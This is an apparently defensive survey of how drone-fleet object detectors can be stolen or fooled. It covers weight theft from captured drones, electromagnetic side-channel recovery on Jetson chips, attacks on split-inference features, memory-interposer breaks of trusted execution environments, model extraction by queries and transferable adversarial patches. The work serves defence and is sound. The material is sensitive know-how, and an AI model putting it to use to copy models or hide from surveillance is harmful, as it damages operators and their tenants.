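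### What one captured drone exposes

The drones in a fleet usually carry the same weights, so a thief needs only one of them. Suppose that each of the 200 drones in the example fleet has a 1% chance per year of reaching someone who can read its weights, and that these losses are independent. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^200 ≈ 0.87

or about 87% a year. If the operator reduces each drone's risk to 0.1%, the fleet's risk is still about 18%. After one such loss, the model on the other 199 drones is no longer secret either.

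A captor can also query the model, even if they can't read its weights. The drone must still work, and the captor must be able to feed it images, perhaps through the camera's connection or by showing the camera a screen. A computer that processes 30 frames a second, the speed Scaleout claims, can answer 108,000 queries an hour. In ten hours it could answer as many as the whole example fleet sends in a day. The captor can choose every image, no gateway limits the number of queries, and the owner has no log to inspect afterwards.

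The weights themselves are even more useful. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on models that run on phones and other devices and the defences against them, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out that someone with a complete model can make adversarial examples more easily and accurately than someone who sees only its answers. With the weights, an attacker can calculate which small changes to an image would affect the detector most, instead of finding them by trial and error. Changes that work on the captured drone's model should generally work on every drone that carries the same model.

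### Protecting the model on a lost drone

The obvious precaution is to encrypt the drone's storage, so that anyone who removes it finds only scrambled data, but developers often don't. Nayan and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Xu and others extracted 211 models from 16,500 Android apps and found that only 19.2% were encrypted. A later study of three app stores found that between 34% and 76% of models, depending on the store, had no protection. These figures are for phone apps, but the Molniya drone's designers evidently left its storage unencrypted too.

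Encryption works only if the captor cannot get the key. If the key is in the same storage as the model, the captor can use it just as the drone does. A secure chip can hold the key instead, but the drone still has to decrypt the model to run it. Nayan and colleagues describe attackers who wait for decryption and then copy the readable model from the device's memory. Encrypted storage therefore protects the model well on a drone that has lost power, but much less well on one that lands intact and can still start.

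Secure boot makes it harder for a captor to reach the drone's memory. When the drone starts, a small program built into the chip checks that the manufacturer or operator has signed the next piece of software, which checks the piece after it, and so on. The captor then cannot simply install an operating system that copies the model from memory, but they can still look for a flaw in the approved software. They can also use the drone as a private query service by feeding it images. Secure boot does not prevent this, because the drone is running the software its owner intended.

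Erasing the key would stop both uses, if the drone can tell that it is lost. It might erase the key when someone opens its case, when it lands outside a permitted area or when it has been out of contact for too long. But a crash may cut the power before it can do so. The drone might also erase its key when it isn't lost. If it does this whenever it loses contact, it gives up the main advantage of an onboard model, and an enemy with a jammer could disable the detectors of an entire fleet.

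A drone can avoid the power problem by keeping the key only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. The ground station sends the key before takeoff, and a crash that disconnects the battery erases it. The encrypted model on the wreck is then useless without another copy of the key. This would suit an attack drone that flies once, or a patrol drone that returns to the same dock every day. However, a drone that restarts in mid-flight would lose its detector until it could get the key again, and a captor who finds the drone with its battery still connected has some time to try to extract the key.

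The operator can also put a smaller model on each drone. A rail-yard drone does not need a model that recognises ships, and a smaller model is easier to run and less valuable to a thief. If each of the five tenants has its own model, a thief who captures one drone gets a model that 40 drones use instead of 200. With the same 1% risk per drone, each tenant's model has about a 33% chance of exposure in a year. But separate models cost more to maintain, and a thief might work out a drone's mission from a model made for it.

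Finally, the operator can replace the model often. This helps most against someone who wants to evade the fleet, because an adversarial example that fools last month's detector may fail against this month's. The example may still work, particularly if the operator trained both versions on mostly the same images. As with a model copied by query, replacement does little against a competitor who wants a detector to sell. Drones that miss an update will also keep carrying a model that the captor already has.

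Nayan and colleagues tried representative published attacks and defences on real models and found that these did not always perform as well as the original papers reported. Some also needed a lot of computing and power, which would shorten a small drone's flight.

### Recovering weights from a chip's emissions

Even if encryption and secure boot work perfectly, the drone's computer may leak information while it runs. In *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026) survey attacks that use side channels such as power consumption and electromagnetic emissions. They consider drones and other devices outside data centres particularly exposed, because an attacker can often get hold of one and attach measuring equipment, and because cheap devices tend to have little protection against tampering.

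The most relevant experiments used the same family of Nvidia computers as Scaleout's drones. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from a Jetson Nano and a Jetson Orin Nano by measuring their electromagnetic emissions, which vary slightly with the numbers the chip is processing. The researchers ran a model on many known inputs and recorded the emissions each time. For each unknown weight, they tried every plausible value, predicted how the emissions would vary if it were correct, and kept the value whose predictions best matched the recordings.

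This laboratory work required full physical access. The researchers removed the heatsink from each computer, cooled the computer with a fan and placed a probe close to the circuits. They also assumed that the attacker knows the model's design, though not its weights, and has an identical computer to practise on. Neither requirement would be much of an obstacle for a public design such as YOLOv8 Nano running on a computer that anyone can buy.

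The test model was EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of weights, which the researchers filled with random values for the experiment. They recovered only a small part of it:

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Time to record emissions | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align the recordings | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Layers reached | First two | First only |
| Values recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

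Once the recordings were ready, each weight took about five or six minutes to calculate. At six minutes each, a million weights would take more than 11 years on one machine, although an attacker could divide the work among many. The Orin Nano was harder to attack beyond the first layer because it combined four weights in a single step there, so the researchers would have had to guess all four together. Each weight had 256 possible values, so there were 256^4, or about 4.3 billion, combinations to consider. Horvath and colleagues concluded that recovering the full model was beyond their own computing resources, but not beyond those of a wealthy company or a state.

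The attack has since become more efficient. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small test network on a Jetson Orin Nano. They needed about 100,000 recordings on average, compared with about 300,000 in earlier work on that computer. They still describe recovering a whole model as challenging, but point out that an attacker may not need every weight. If the owner has made a small adjustment to a published model and left the rest unchanged, the attacker only has to recover the adjustment. An operator that gives each tenant a lightly adapted version of an open-weight model could be vulnerable in this way.

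*Kraken* also includes measurements taken through glass from a metre away. A working attack at that range would be a concern for drones in service, but the researchers do not consider it practical yet. They measured a large desktop graphics card and assumed that they already knew seven of every eight weights they examined.

Nvidia acknowledged the *BarraCUDA* findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which is hard to do for a drone that may crash in a field. Designers can add shielding, or randomize the order of the chip's calculations so that the recordings are harder to interpret. But a captor has time to remove shielding, and *BarraCUDA* warns that some protections slow the model down, which may be unacceptable when a drone needs answers in real time.

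A thief with this kind of access may find it easier to train a substitute on the model's answers. The attack on the Jetson Nano needed up to 20 million recordings, each made while the computer processed an input. Someone who can run a captured drone's model that many times could save its answers instead of recording emissions, without using a probe or opening the computer. Recovering weights from emissions makes sense mainly for someone who needs the exact model and is willing to spend heavily to get it.

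## The case for edge servers and divided models

An edge server is a compromise between a distant server and a computer on the drone. A machine in a trailer or at the foot of a phone mast can run a much larger detector than a drone can because it has mains power and doesn't have to fly. Frames reach it over a few kilometres of radio instead of crossing the internet. If the site loses its backhaul, the connection to the rest of the operator's network, drones within radio range can still get answers. Scaleout's test for the Swedish Air Force tested this arrangement, since the computer it cut off was on the ground.

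The radio link between drone and server is still a weak point. In *Distributed CNN Inference on Resource-Constrained UAVs for Surveillance Systems*, Jouhari, Al-Ali and colleagues (2021) point out that weather and tall buildings can disrupt contact with ground servers, and that surveillance drones constantly send large images although incidents are rare. In *DNN Task Assignment in UAV Networks*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) raise the same objection to edge servers, because unstable air-to-ground links can cause long delays or failures. Both groups prefer to share the work among the drones. Edge servers therefore suit fleets that stay near a fixed site, such as the rail yard, where the operator can choose where to put the antennas.

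### How drones share edge servers

When a fleet has several edge servers, a scheduler has to assign each drone to a server. Qi and Liwang (2026), in *Predictive Scheduling and Model Sharing for Continuous UAV Edge Inference*, simulated 20 to 100 drones and ten edge servers in an area 1.2 kilometres square. Each drone sends one request a second and needs the answer within 0.9 seconds. The servers can use three versions of a model, of 20, 40 and 70 megabytes. Each server has 100 megabytes for models, so it can't hold the two larger versions together. Drones that use the same version on the same server share one copy.

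The time a drone waits is the sum of four delays: uploading the image, computing the answer, fetching the drone's saved session if another server has it, and loading the model if the server doesn't already hold it. The computing delay grows as more drones use the server. If k identical requests each need L processor cycles, and the server performs C cycles a second, each request takes

kL / C seconds

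With values from the middle of the simulation's ranges, one request to the medium model takes about 0.07 seconds to compute, and ten at once take about 0.68 seconds each. Uploading adds 0.1 seconds on the slowest acceptable link, so all ten still meet the deadline. The largest model needs 1.7 times as much computing, so ten simultaneous requests would take about 1.16 seconds each and miss the deadline. A crowded server therefore has to give some drones a less accurate model.

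The scheduler's first priority is to accept as many requests as possible. It allows longer delays or lower accuracy, within each drone's limits, if this lets it serve one more drone. With 100 drones, it rejected 1.71% of requests, compared with 4.89% when Qi and Liwang restricted it to one version of the model.

Du, Xu and Yu (2026), in *Joint Scheduling of Sensing Data Offloading and Edge Inference for Multi-UAV Networks*, study a closer kind of sharing. Several drones, each with a different sensor, send data to one edge server. The server's model has a separate branch for each drone's data and later combines the branches into one answer. A branch can start as soon as its own data arrives, so the scheduler has to plan the uploads and the computing together. It tries to minimise

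T + λP

where T is the time until the final answer, P is the total gap between the earliest and latest uploads in each group of related streams, and λ sets how much that gap matters. In most of the simulations, the resulting schedules were faster than those from simpler methods that choose the best immediate option at each step.

Neither paper models an attacker, so neither considers extraction. This matters most for Qi and Liwang's scheduler, which puts a model on whichever server can use it. In the run with 100 drones, it loaded about 36 megabytes of models a second across the ten servers. A cautious operator might keep the most valuable version on two or three guarded servers, but would then probably have to reject more requests, and the same kind of simulation could measure how many.

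Du and colleagues' design might make extraction a little harder for someone who controls only one drone, because the answer also depends on input from the other drones. A tenant who owns every drone in the group doesn't face this obstacle.

### More sites to protect

Suppose the example fleet replaces its central server with ten edge servers, each holding the detector. If each site has the same 1% annual risk of losing the weights as each drone in the earlier calculation, the chance that at least one site loses them is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10% a year, compared with 87% for the 200 drones. In practice, the risk per site would differ from the risk per drone, because a server in a locked cabinet is harder to steal than a crashed drone, though the cabinet is much easier to get into than a data centre.

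An attacker who can reach the cabinet can also combine two ways of copying the model. Zhao and colleagues describe an attacker who sends queries and records a side-channel signal, such as power use, while the server answers each one. The attacker then trains the substitute to minimise

ℓ(f′(x), M(x)) + λ ℓ_s(S′(x), S(x))

S(x) is the signal recorded for image x, S′(x) is the attacker's prediction of it, ℓ_s measures the error in that prediction, and λ sets the weight of the signal. The rest of the formula compares the substitute's answers with the target's in the ordinary way. This is a general method rather than an experimental result.

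Working without backhaul also weakens the operator's control over keys. A disconnected edge server has to check keys against its own list. If the operator revokes a stolen drone's key during the outage, the server won't receive the change and will keep answering the thief's queries. The operator could program each server to stop accepting keys after, say, a day without an updated list, but legitimate drones would then lose their detector too.

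Query logs are also harder to keep together. Qi and Liwang's scheduler may move a drone from one server to another as it crosses the area, so the log of its queries for one day could be split across several servers. If each server applied its own daily limit, a tenant could send up to ten times its daily limit of queries. The servers can prevent this by sharing query counts, which uses almost no bandwidth, but only while they are connected. An intruder who controls a server can also falsify its log before sending it on.

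### Dividing the model

An operator might try to avoid putting the whole model in any exposed place. A neural network consists of layers, each of which does calculations on the numbers produced by the layer before. Split inference means running the first layers on one machine and the rest on another:

f(x) = f_c(f_e(x))

Here x is the camera frame, f_e is the part of the model on the near device, and f_c is the part on the server. The near device sends the server the intermediate features, f_e(x), instead of the image. The near device could be the drone, with f_c on an edge server, or an edge server that sends its features to a distant cloud.

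Engineers originally wanted to divide models to save bandwidth. Jouhari and colleagues describe the usual reasoning that the first layers need little computation and produce features that take up less space than the image. Whether this holds depends on the model and where the engineer divides it. Tang and colleagues measured three common networks, including the detector YOLOv5, and found that most of the computation was in the first half and that the amount of data leaving each layer varied considerably. A badly placed division could leave the drone with most of the computation and still make it send more data than the original image.

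Dividing a model protects it when a drone is captured only if the drone stores just f_e, which can't identify anything on its own. In both of these studies of sharing work among drones, the drones store the other layers too. The drones in Jouhari and colleagues' system carry copies of the trained model so that any of them can run whichever layers the scheduler assigns. Tang and colleagues likewise equip every drone with trained models. That makes sense if drones may lose contact with each other and their neighbours have to take over, but it gives a thief as much as an ordinary onboard model would. An operator who wants the security benefit has to fix the division in advance and give up this flexibility.

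### What an attacker can do with the features

Split inference also lets attackers intercept the intermediate features that pass between the parts of the model. In *Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning*, Rossolini, Brau and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features help an attacker make adversarial examples. Their attacker can read the features and sometimes the final answers, but doesn't know the model's weights, design or split point.

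The attacker must first work out how the features are arranged. Inside the network they form a stack of small grids, called channels, but the near device sends them as one long list. Numbers from neighbouring parts of a grid tend to rise and fall together. The researchers collected the lists for a batch of images, calculated how strongly each pair of positions varied together, and looked for a pattern that repeated at the width of the grid. Suppose a list has 16,384 numbers and the pattern repeats every 16. If the images are square, each grid is 16 by 16, and there must be 16,384 / 256 = 64 channels. With 512 images, the method found the correct width in every case they tested. Smaller batches gave a less reliable pattern.

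The attacker then builds a substitute g in two parts, g_e and g_c, and adds a few layers so that its features have the same shape as the target's. For each image, training tries to minimise

α‖f_e(x) − g_e(x)‖² + β ℓ(g(x), f(x))

The α term measures how far the substitute's features are from the target's, and the β term measures how far its final answers are from the target's. Ordinary extraction uses only the final answers.

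The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They used 5,000 images to train the substitute and another 5,000 to test attacks on three image classifiers. These were the main results against one of them, ResNet56:

| Attack | Success without features | Success with features |
|---|---|---|
| Query-based (GFCS): uses the substitute as a guide while querying the target | 69% | 96% |
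| Transferred (PGD): makes the altered image on the substitute alone, then tries it on the target | 61% | 96% |

The transferred attack changed the images only slightly, altering no colour value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Hiding the target's answers during training made little difference. In the same query-based attack, a substitute trained on the features and the images' true labels, without the target's answers, also succeeded about 96% of the time. The features also raised GFCS's success rate from 81% to 98% in a test against the classifier VGG16 with a maximum of 25 queries and no limit on how much the image could change. Its successful attacks took an average of 6 queries instead of 17, few enough that most query limits would not catch them.

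Features helped the attacker less in other tests. On a set of house-number photographs, they raised the success of the transferred attack on ResNet50 from 62% to between 73% and 79%, depending on where the researchers divided the models. With another classifier, MobileNetV2, features from later divisions helped the attack, but those from an early division did not. On CIFAR-10, a substitute divided in a very different place from the target could do worse than one trained without features. But the attacker can train several substitutes on the same intercepted data and keep the one that classifies ordinary images best. The researchers found that this substitute was usually also the best for making adversarial examples.

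The features made attacks much more successful but improved the substitute's accuracy only slightly, so a competitor who wants a detector to sell would gain little from them. They could greatly help someone who wants to fool the fleet, although the researchers altered image files directly, and hiding a real truck from a camera is harder. The researchers also tested only small image classifiers, so the results may not carry over to a detector that has to find many objects in a large frame.

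The attack also requires readable features, and Rossolini and colleagues assume that the attacker has got past any encryption. Properly encrypting the link would stop an ordinary eavesdropper. Even without encryption, an eavesdropper would need the image that produced each set of features to train the substitute. In split inference that image stays on the near device, so the eavesdropper would have to film the same scene or reconstruct the image.

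A dishonest tenant has neither problem, since its own drone takes the image and calculates the features. Rossolini and colleagues describe such a customer, who is allowed to see the features and uses them to attack the service's other customers. Link encryption can't prevent this, because the tenant may be able to read the features on its own drone before encrypting them.

### Putting the model in a trusted execution environment

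The main answer to these problems is to run the model, or its sensitive part, in a trusted execution environment. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, a page about research on these environments, explains that modern versions aim to protect entire virtual machines or graphics processors even from an attacker who fully controls the system's software. The processor encrypts the protected data in main memory. It can also attest to the software it is running by signing a description of it with a key built into the hardware. The model's owner checks the signature, then sends the key that decrypts the weights.

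If an edge server runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, an intruder with the server's administrator password should be unable to read the weights. Such an environment can also protect a drone's share of a divided model, and can hide the features until the drone has encrypted them. It doesn't stop anyone from copying the model by querying it.

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that on small devices, putting a whole model in a trusted execution environment can make it up to 50 times slower, because the environment computes much more slowly than the graphics processor outside it. At that rate, a detector that normally takes 30 milliseconds would need 1.5 seconds. Some newer Nvidia server processors have their own protection, so an expensive edge server may avoid most of this delay, but a drone or a cheap box in a trailer may not.

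Designers have tried to save time by protecting only part of the model and running the rest on an ordinary graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues reviewed this research and tested one example of each of five approaches. The first protected the first four layers, the second only the last layer, and the third the 1% of weights with the largest values. The fourth protected randomly chosen layers, and the fifth protected one type of layer throughout the model. Both of these also disguised the weights they left unprotected.

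The attacker in these tests could read everything outside the environment. They could also download a public model like the one the owner had started from, and make fewer queries than 1% of the number of images in the owner's training set. They combined the exposed weights with the public model, then used the queries to train the combined model into a substitute.

The partial protection hardly worked. When the whole model was inside the environment, the attacker's substitutes were not very accurate. They were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate with partial protection, and 4.24 times as accurate with none. Partial protection therefore left the attacker with about 90% of the accuracy available from a completely exposed model. Zhang and colleagues also found no reliable rule for choosing which part to protect, because the best choice varied between models and datasets.

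They attribute the weakness to training the model before dividing it. Training a public model further on private images changes weights throughout the model, so any part left outside the protected hardware reveals something about the private data. Their own design, TEESlice, divides the model before training. The public model stays outside, unchanged, and the owner trains small additional pieces that run inside. In their tests, TEESlice was as secure as protecting the whole model, added less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier partial designs, and lost no accuracy.

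These results also suggest a risk in split inference, where a captured drone gives the thief the early layers while the later ones stay on the server. The comparison isn't exact, because the approach that left the early layers exposed protected only the last layer, and a real split could expose much less of the model. Still, half of a detector adapted from a public model may be useful to a thief. The TEESlice approach might suit a fleet well, with public layers on the drones and all the privately trained ones on the server.

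Zhang and colleagues assumed that users see only a label, not a confidence score, which was true of all 24 phone apps they checked. Drone detectors often return scores, so someone querying the example fleet's detector could learn more than from labels alone, even if the whole detector were protected. The researchers also assumed that the protected environment doesn't leak information.

### Physical attacks at unattended sites

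Recent attacks have made it harder to assume that the environment doesn't leak when someone has physical access to the hardware. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device called an interposer between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between the two. According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment used ordinary electronic parts and cost less than $1,000. It let the researchers extract cryptographic keys from environments made by both Intel and AMD.

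*TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against such attacks, explains the weakness. Under a given encryption key, the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way. An observer can't read the data directly, but can see when a value repeats or changes and work out secrets from these patterns. Another attack from 2025, Battering RAM, exploits the same weakness with an interposer that maps several memory addresses to one physical location.

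A software update can't change how the processor encrypts memory. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel once sold a personal-computer environment that varied the encryption on every write, but discontinued it partly because of its effect on performance. The paper concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic as of 2026. AMD's security bulletin *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the company plans no fix because it never designed its technology to resist physical attacks.

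This matters much less in a guarded data centre, because an attacker has to install the interposer on the machine itself. An edge server in a trailer beside a rail yard may have no visitors for weeks, so someone who breaks in on a Friday night could have the whole weekend to work.

A stolen attestation key would be especially useful to an attacker. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail can extract these keys, and that attackers can use them to undermine Nvidia's protection for graphics processors and run AI workloads without protection. An attacker might be able to make an unprotected computer pass the owner's check, and the owner would then send it the decryption key for the weights. The attacker would have the complete model without recovering it piece by piece from a protected chip.

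Even a slow leak from a drone's trusted execution environment can be serious. Rossolini and colleagues consider an attacker who can extract far too little information to copy the weights, but enough to get the short key that encrypts the drone's link. With that key, the attacker can read all the features the drone sends.

Operators can make these attacks harder by putting alarms on cabinets and by recording which processor belongs at which site, so that a copied attestation key is less useful elsewhere. Fitting an interposer normally means switching the server off, so the owner could also withhold the decryption key after an unexplained shutdown until somebody has inspected the machine. But a server that restarts during a backhaul failure would then be useless until the connection returned or a technician arrived. This would be a particular problem after a storm, which might cut the power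 and the backhaul together.

### Sharing an accelerator

An edge server at a phone mast may also run programs for companies that have nothing to do with drones. These programs may share an accelerator (a chip, such as a graphics processor, that runs models quickly), so one customer may be able to learn something about another's model without touching the hardware.

Mohammadi and colleagues describe one such attack, Leaky DNN. A shared graphics processor switches between customers' programs, saving the state of one before it resumes another. The attacker runs a program on the same processor and measures the small delays this switching causes. The delays reveal the types and order of the layers in another customer's model.

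*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in graphics memory, describes an attack in which a customer sends extra traffic over a server's internal connections and measures how much that traffic slows down. According to the paper, such timing attacks reveal only coarse properties, such as a model's size or general design, which is much less than the weights. These properties would help an attacker choose a similar design for a substitute model, unless the fleet uses a well-known public detector.

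A more dangerous leak can happen if the accelerator doesn't clear its memory properly between customers, because the next program might find data left by the previous one, possibly including weights. *CloakLM* calls these attacks powerful but points out that they depend on poor isolation or incomplete clearing. An operator can test for both before sharing the machine.

Shared hardware can also leak information about a customer's images. *Shape and Substance* (2026) reports that an attacker can infer properties of another user's private inputs by observing shared hardware, without seeing the model's answers. The experiments used vision-language models running on a local computer, so they don't show how much would leak from a drone detector on an edge server. But a customer that inspects sensitive sites may care more about protecting its images than about protecting the operator's weights.

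The tenants in the example fleet are less able to carry out such attacks than the other customers at a phone mast. They submit images and receive answers but don't run programs on the server, so they can't directly measure its memory or how it switches between tasks. They can still time their own requests. In Qi and Liwang's simulation, ten identical requests take ten times as long to compute as one, so on a similar system a tenant could estimate how busy the other tenants are. This might reveal that another tenant has launched a search, but hardly anything about the model.

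The simplest protection is to give the detector its own accelerator and not run outside customers' code on it. The five tenants could still share the detector, so the operator would keep much of the saving from sharing. A small site with one accelerator would have to turn away its other customers or buy a second one. An operator that rents space on someone else's edge server may not be able to use this protection unless the contract guarantees separate hardware and the operator can verify it.

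## The case that copying by query is a small risk

Attested cameras, cabinet alarms and separate accelerators all cost money, and an operator may reasonably doubt that the risk of copying by query justifies the expense. Many drone detectors are public models trained a little further on aerial pictures, so much of what a thief would copy is already free to download. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) used such a detector, a YOLOv3 model trained first on a public set of everyday photographs and then on a public set of cars seen from above.

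Labelled aerial pictures are easy to get too. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) trained ten detectors on DOTA, a public set of 2,806 images containing 188,282 labelled objects of 15 kinds. Someone who wants to detect aircraft or ships could train a detector on the same images without querying a fleet's service.

If the public pictures don't cover what an attacker needs, the attacker has to collect others, and can then label them by hand. If drawing the boxes takes a minute per frame, one person could label 10,000 frames in about 167 hours, or roughly a month's work. Copying by query saves that month, but the attacker still needs the images. A company that can afford to fly drones has little reason to risk a lawsuit to save a month's wages.

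The target's answers may be worth more than the labeling wages they save. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) found that a copy trained on the same sentences as the original could learn faster than the original had, so stolen translations were sometimes better training material than professional ones. But translation is very different from drawing boxes around vehicles, so the finding may not apply here.

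### Access and easier thefts

Most outsiders can't query a drone fleet's detector. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They found that companies generally let people either both query a model and see its outputs or do neither. They also concluded that research on model extraction assumes impractically large numbers of queries.

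Neither finding is much reason to think the risk is small for the example fleet, because its five tenants have access by contract and each sends 216,000 frames on an ordinary day. Grosse and colleagues also warn that some attacks need few queries, and they found that all six attacks they studied, including model extraction, were relevant in practice.

The sceptic can also argue that a thief would steal something directly instead of copying the model through queries. Grosse and colleagues point out that anyone who can get at the model itself has no need to copy it this way. An intruder on the central server might take the weights or the query log. This argument is good for intruders but weaker for stolen credentials, because a key may give access only to the service, and the thief then has to query the model anyway. A dishonest tenant doesn't need to break in anywhere, and sending extra frames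 is much less conspicuous than attacking a server.

Practitioners have raised several of these doubts. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) asked them about threats to AI, including copying a model through its interface. Across all the threats, their reasons for not worrying included that another threat was more likely, that the model was short-lived and that they doubted anyone would attack. But some thought an attack would be easy, or worried that a competitor would profit from one.

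### An early test and the replies

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) tested whether extraction seriously threatens complex models. They used an attack called Knockoff Nets, in which the attacker knows nothing about the target's task and sends it a large number of varied photographs. They built five image classifiers from a public model, for tasks such as recognising birds and traffic signs, and sent each one 100,000 photographs from a general collection. The substitutes trained on the classifiers' answers reached between 75% and 97% of their targets' accuracy.

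The attack was much less effective against a target that was not based on a public model. The substitute for the traffic-sign classifier reached 97% of the target's accuracy, but only 59% when the researchers had designed and trained the target from scratch. The attack also did badly when the target had hundreds of classes and returned only a label.

The first of these limits complicates the sceptic's case, because a detector adapted from a public model contains less that is worth stealing but may also be the easiest kind to copy. Atli and colleagues also considered a more realistic attacker, who knows the target's task and has plenty of suitable images. They concluded that this attacker could be very effective and "virtually undetectable". A dishonest tenant with 40 camera drones would have both the knowledge and the images.

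Later work has weakened the objection about query numbers. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) describes an attack on image classifiers that uses no real images and needs roughly a hundredth of the queries that comparable attacks use to do about as well. The paper also reports that a substitute trained from scratch copies a target better if the target was also trained from scratch. The 59% may therefore partly reflect a mismatch, since the substitute in that test started as a public model. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a guide to the attack, rates its difficulty as low to moderate when a service lacks safeguards such as query limits.

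### The absence of public drone cases

No public report appears to describe anyone copying a drone service's model by querying it. The closest example is an invented scenario from Mindgard, an AI security company, about a military contractor's system for spotting drones in aerial images.

How much this silence tells us depends on how often such copying would come to light. Suppose 20 customers had copied drone detectors in this way. If each case had a 20% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be

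0.8^20 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. If each had only a 2% chance, it would be 0.98^20, or about 67%.

The lower rate seems more realistic for a careful tenant. TDWI's *What is model stealing* (2026) explains that the queries look like legitimate use and that courts have heard too few cases to set clear precedents. An owner who noticed the copying might therefore prefer to end the contract quietly instead of telling other customers and starting an uncertain lawsuit. A trade-secret claim would also require the owner to show that it took reasonable steps to protect the model, which could be hard if it had dismissed the risk.

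Language-model companies have reported large copying campaigns, so some cases do come to light. But drone services that run one detector for many customers are fairly rare, so the lack of reported drone cases may reflect few opportunities. It is still decent evidence that nobody is copying drone models on the scale that Anthropic described, but very weak evidence that no patient tenant has copied one.

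### What rare footage adds

A detector's architecture is usually worth little, but its owner may have trained it on footage that few others can get. Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, a platform for training battlefield AI, holds more than 5 million annotated frames. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that British companies can now use the platform, but only inside a secure perimeter from which they can't download the dataset.

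Commercial suppliers sell access to similar material. *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that a dataset for NATO and Ukrainian users has gained more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war. According to RBC-Ukraine, the footage is already labelled. Peter Kant, whose company Enabled Intelligence supplies it, says its authenticity is extremely difficult to recreate. Kant has a commercial interest in the footage, but Ukraine's restrictions suggest that its government also considers such footage valuable. It may become less scarce, since Glavcom reports that more than thirty Ukrainian teams already train models on combat data through another platform.

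A model trained on this footage presumably carries some of the footage's value outside the perimeter, but an attacker who queries the model recovers only part of that value. An attacker with no pictures of a rare missile launcher can't ask the detector to label one. When Atli and colleagues copied a ten-class classifier, the copy reached 93% of the original's accuracy overall but only 88% on deer and 82% on horses, two classes the original had rarely given as answers. A copied drone detector may likewise be worst at recognizing the rare objects that made the original valuable.

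An army has plenty of pictures of its own vehicles and can label them without help, but it does not know which vehicles the enemy's drones would miss.

### How good a copy has to be

A company that wants to sell a detector gains from copying one only if the copy is more accurate than anything the company could build for the same money from public models and its own labels. The case that copying is a small risk is strongest for this commercial copying, particularly when the detector finds ordinary cars and people.

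Someone who wants to hide a truck can use a much worse copy. It only has to respond to trucks similarly to the target, even if it is useless at finding boats.

Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to this danger. *DeepSteal* (2021), which studied stealing weights from computer memory, measured accuracy, fidelity and the success of transferred adversarial examples separately. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) cautions that research on copying models and research on fooling them are often hard to compare because their purposes and tests differ.

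Closer copies do seem to help attackers who want to fool a model. Wang et al. (2021), in *Black-Box Dissector*, used copies of a classifier of tiny photographs to make adversarial examples. Examples made with copies from earlier extraction methods fooled the original classifier between 16% and 67% of the time. Their own method, which they argue produces closer copies, improved on the earlier ones by 4.91% to 16.20%.

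An attacker, such as a tenant, might also want to learn about the shared detector's training data, for example whether it includes footage of a rival's site. In membership inference, an attacker uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular image was in its training set. The attacker can get those outputs directly from the target, so a substitute adds little. In attribute inference, the attacker looks for broader facts about the training data, and Grosse and colleagues list the model's weights among the requirements. A substitute trained on other images has different weights, so even a very faithful one would probably be a poor replacement. This attacker has more reason to steal the original weights than to train a copy.

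### Hiding objects from aerial detectors

A mediocre copy could help most with hiding from a fleet, provided that a pattern made to fool one detector also fools another. Lian and colleagues tested this with aerial images of aircraft. They trained ten detectors on the same public dataset, made a patterned patch against each one and tried every patch on every detector. They measured average precision, which falls when a detector misses aircraft or reports ones that aren't there, and counted each detector's result on unaltered images as 100%.

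The table shows how much precision remained when the patch came from a different detector. For comparison, it includes a patch of random noise, which hides part of the aircraft but isn't designed to fool anything.

| Target detector | Random noise on the aircraft | Transferred patch on the aircraft | Transferred patch beside the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94% | 9–66% | 45–58% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81% | 30–69% | 34–47% |
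| YOLOv5 (five sizes) | 95–97% | 66–92% | 51–75% |
| Swin Transformer | 89% | 79–86% | 58–69% |

The paper's headline figure for transferred patches is a drop of 85.48%, which is the gap between random noise and the most successful patch on YOLOv2, the oldest YOLO model tested. The YOLOv5 and Swin detectors kept between half and nine-tenths of their precision. A loss of that size could still help someone moving many vehicles who can accept that the drones will find some of them, but it wouldn't reliably hide any particular vehicle.

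These attacks worked without extraction because the detectors used to make the patches had the same training data as the targets. This partly supports the sceptic, since an attacker may not need to query a fleet that uses public designs and public data. If the fleet's detector was trained on private footage, a copy might make up for the data the attacker lacks, but the experiments don't show how much it would help.

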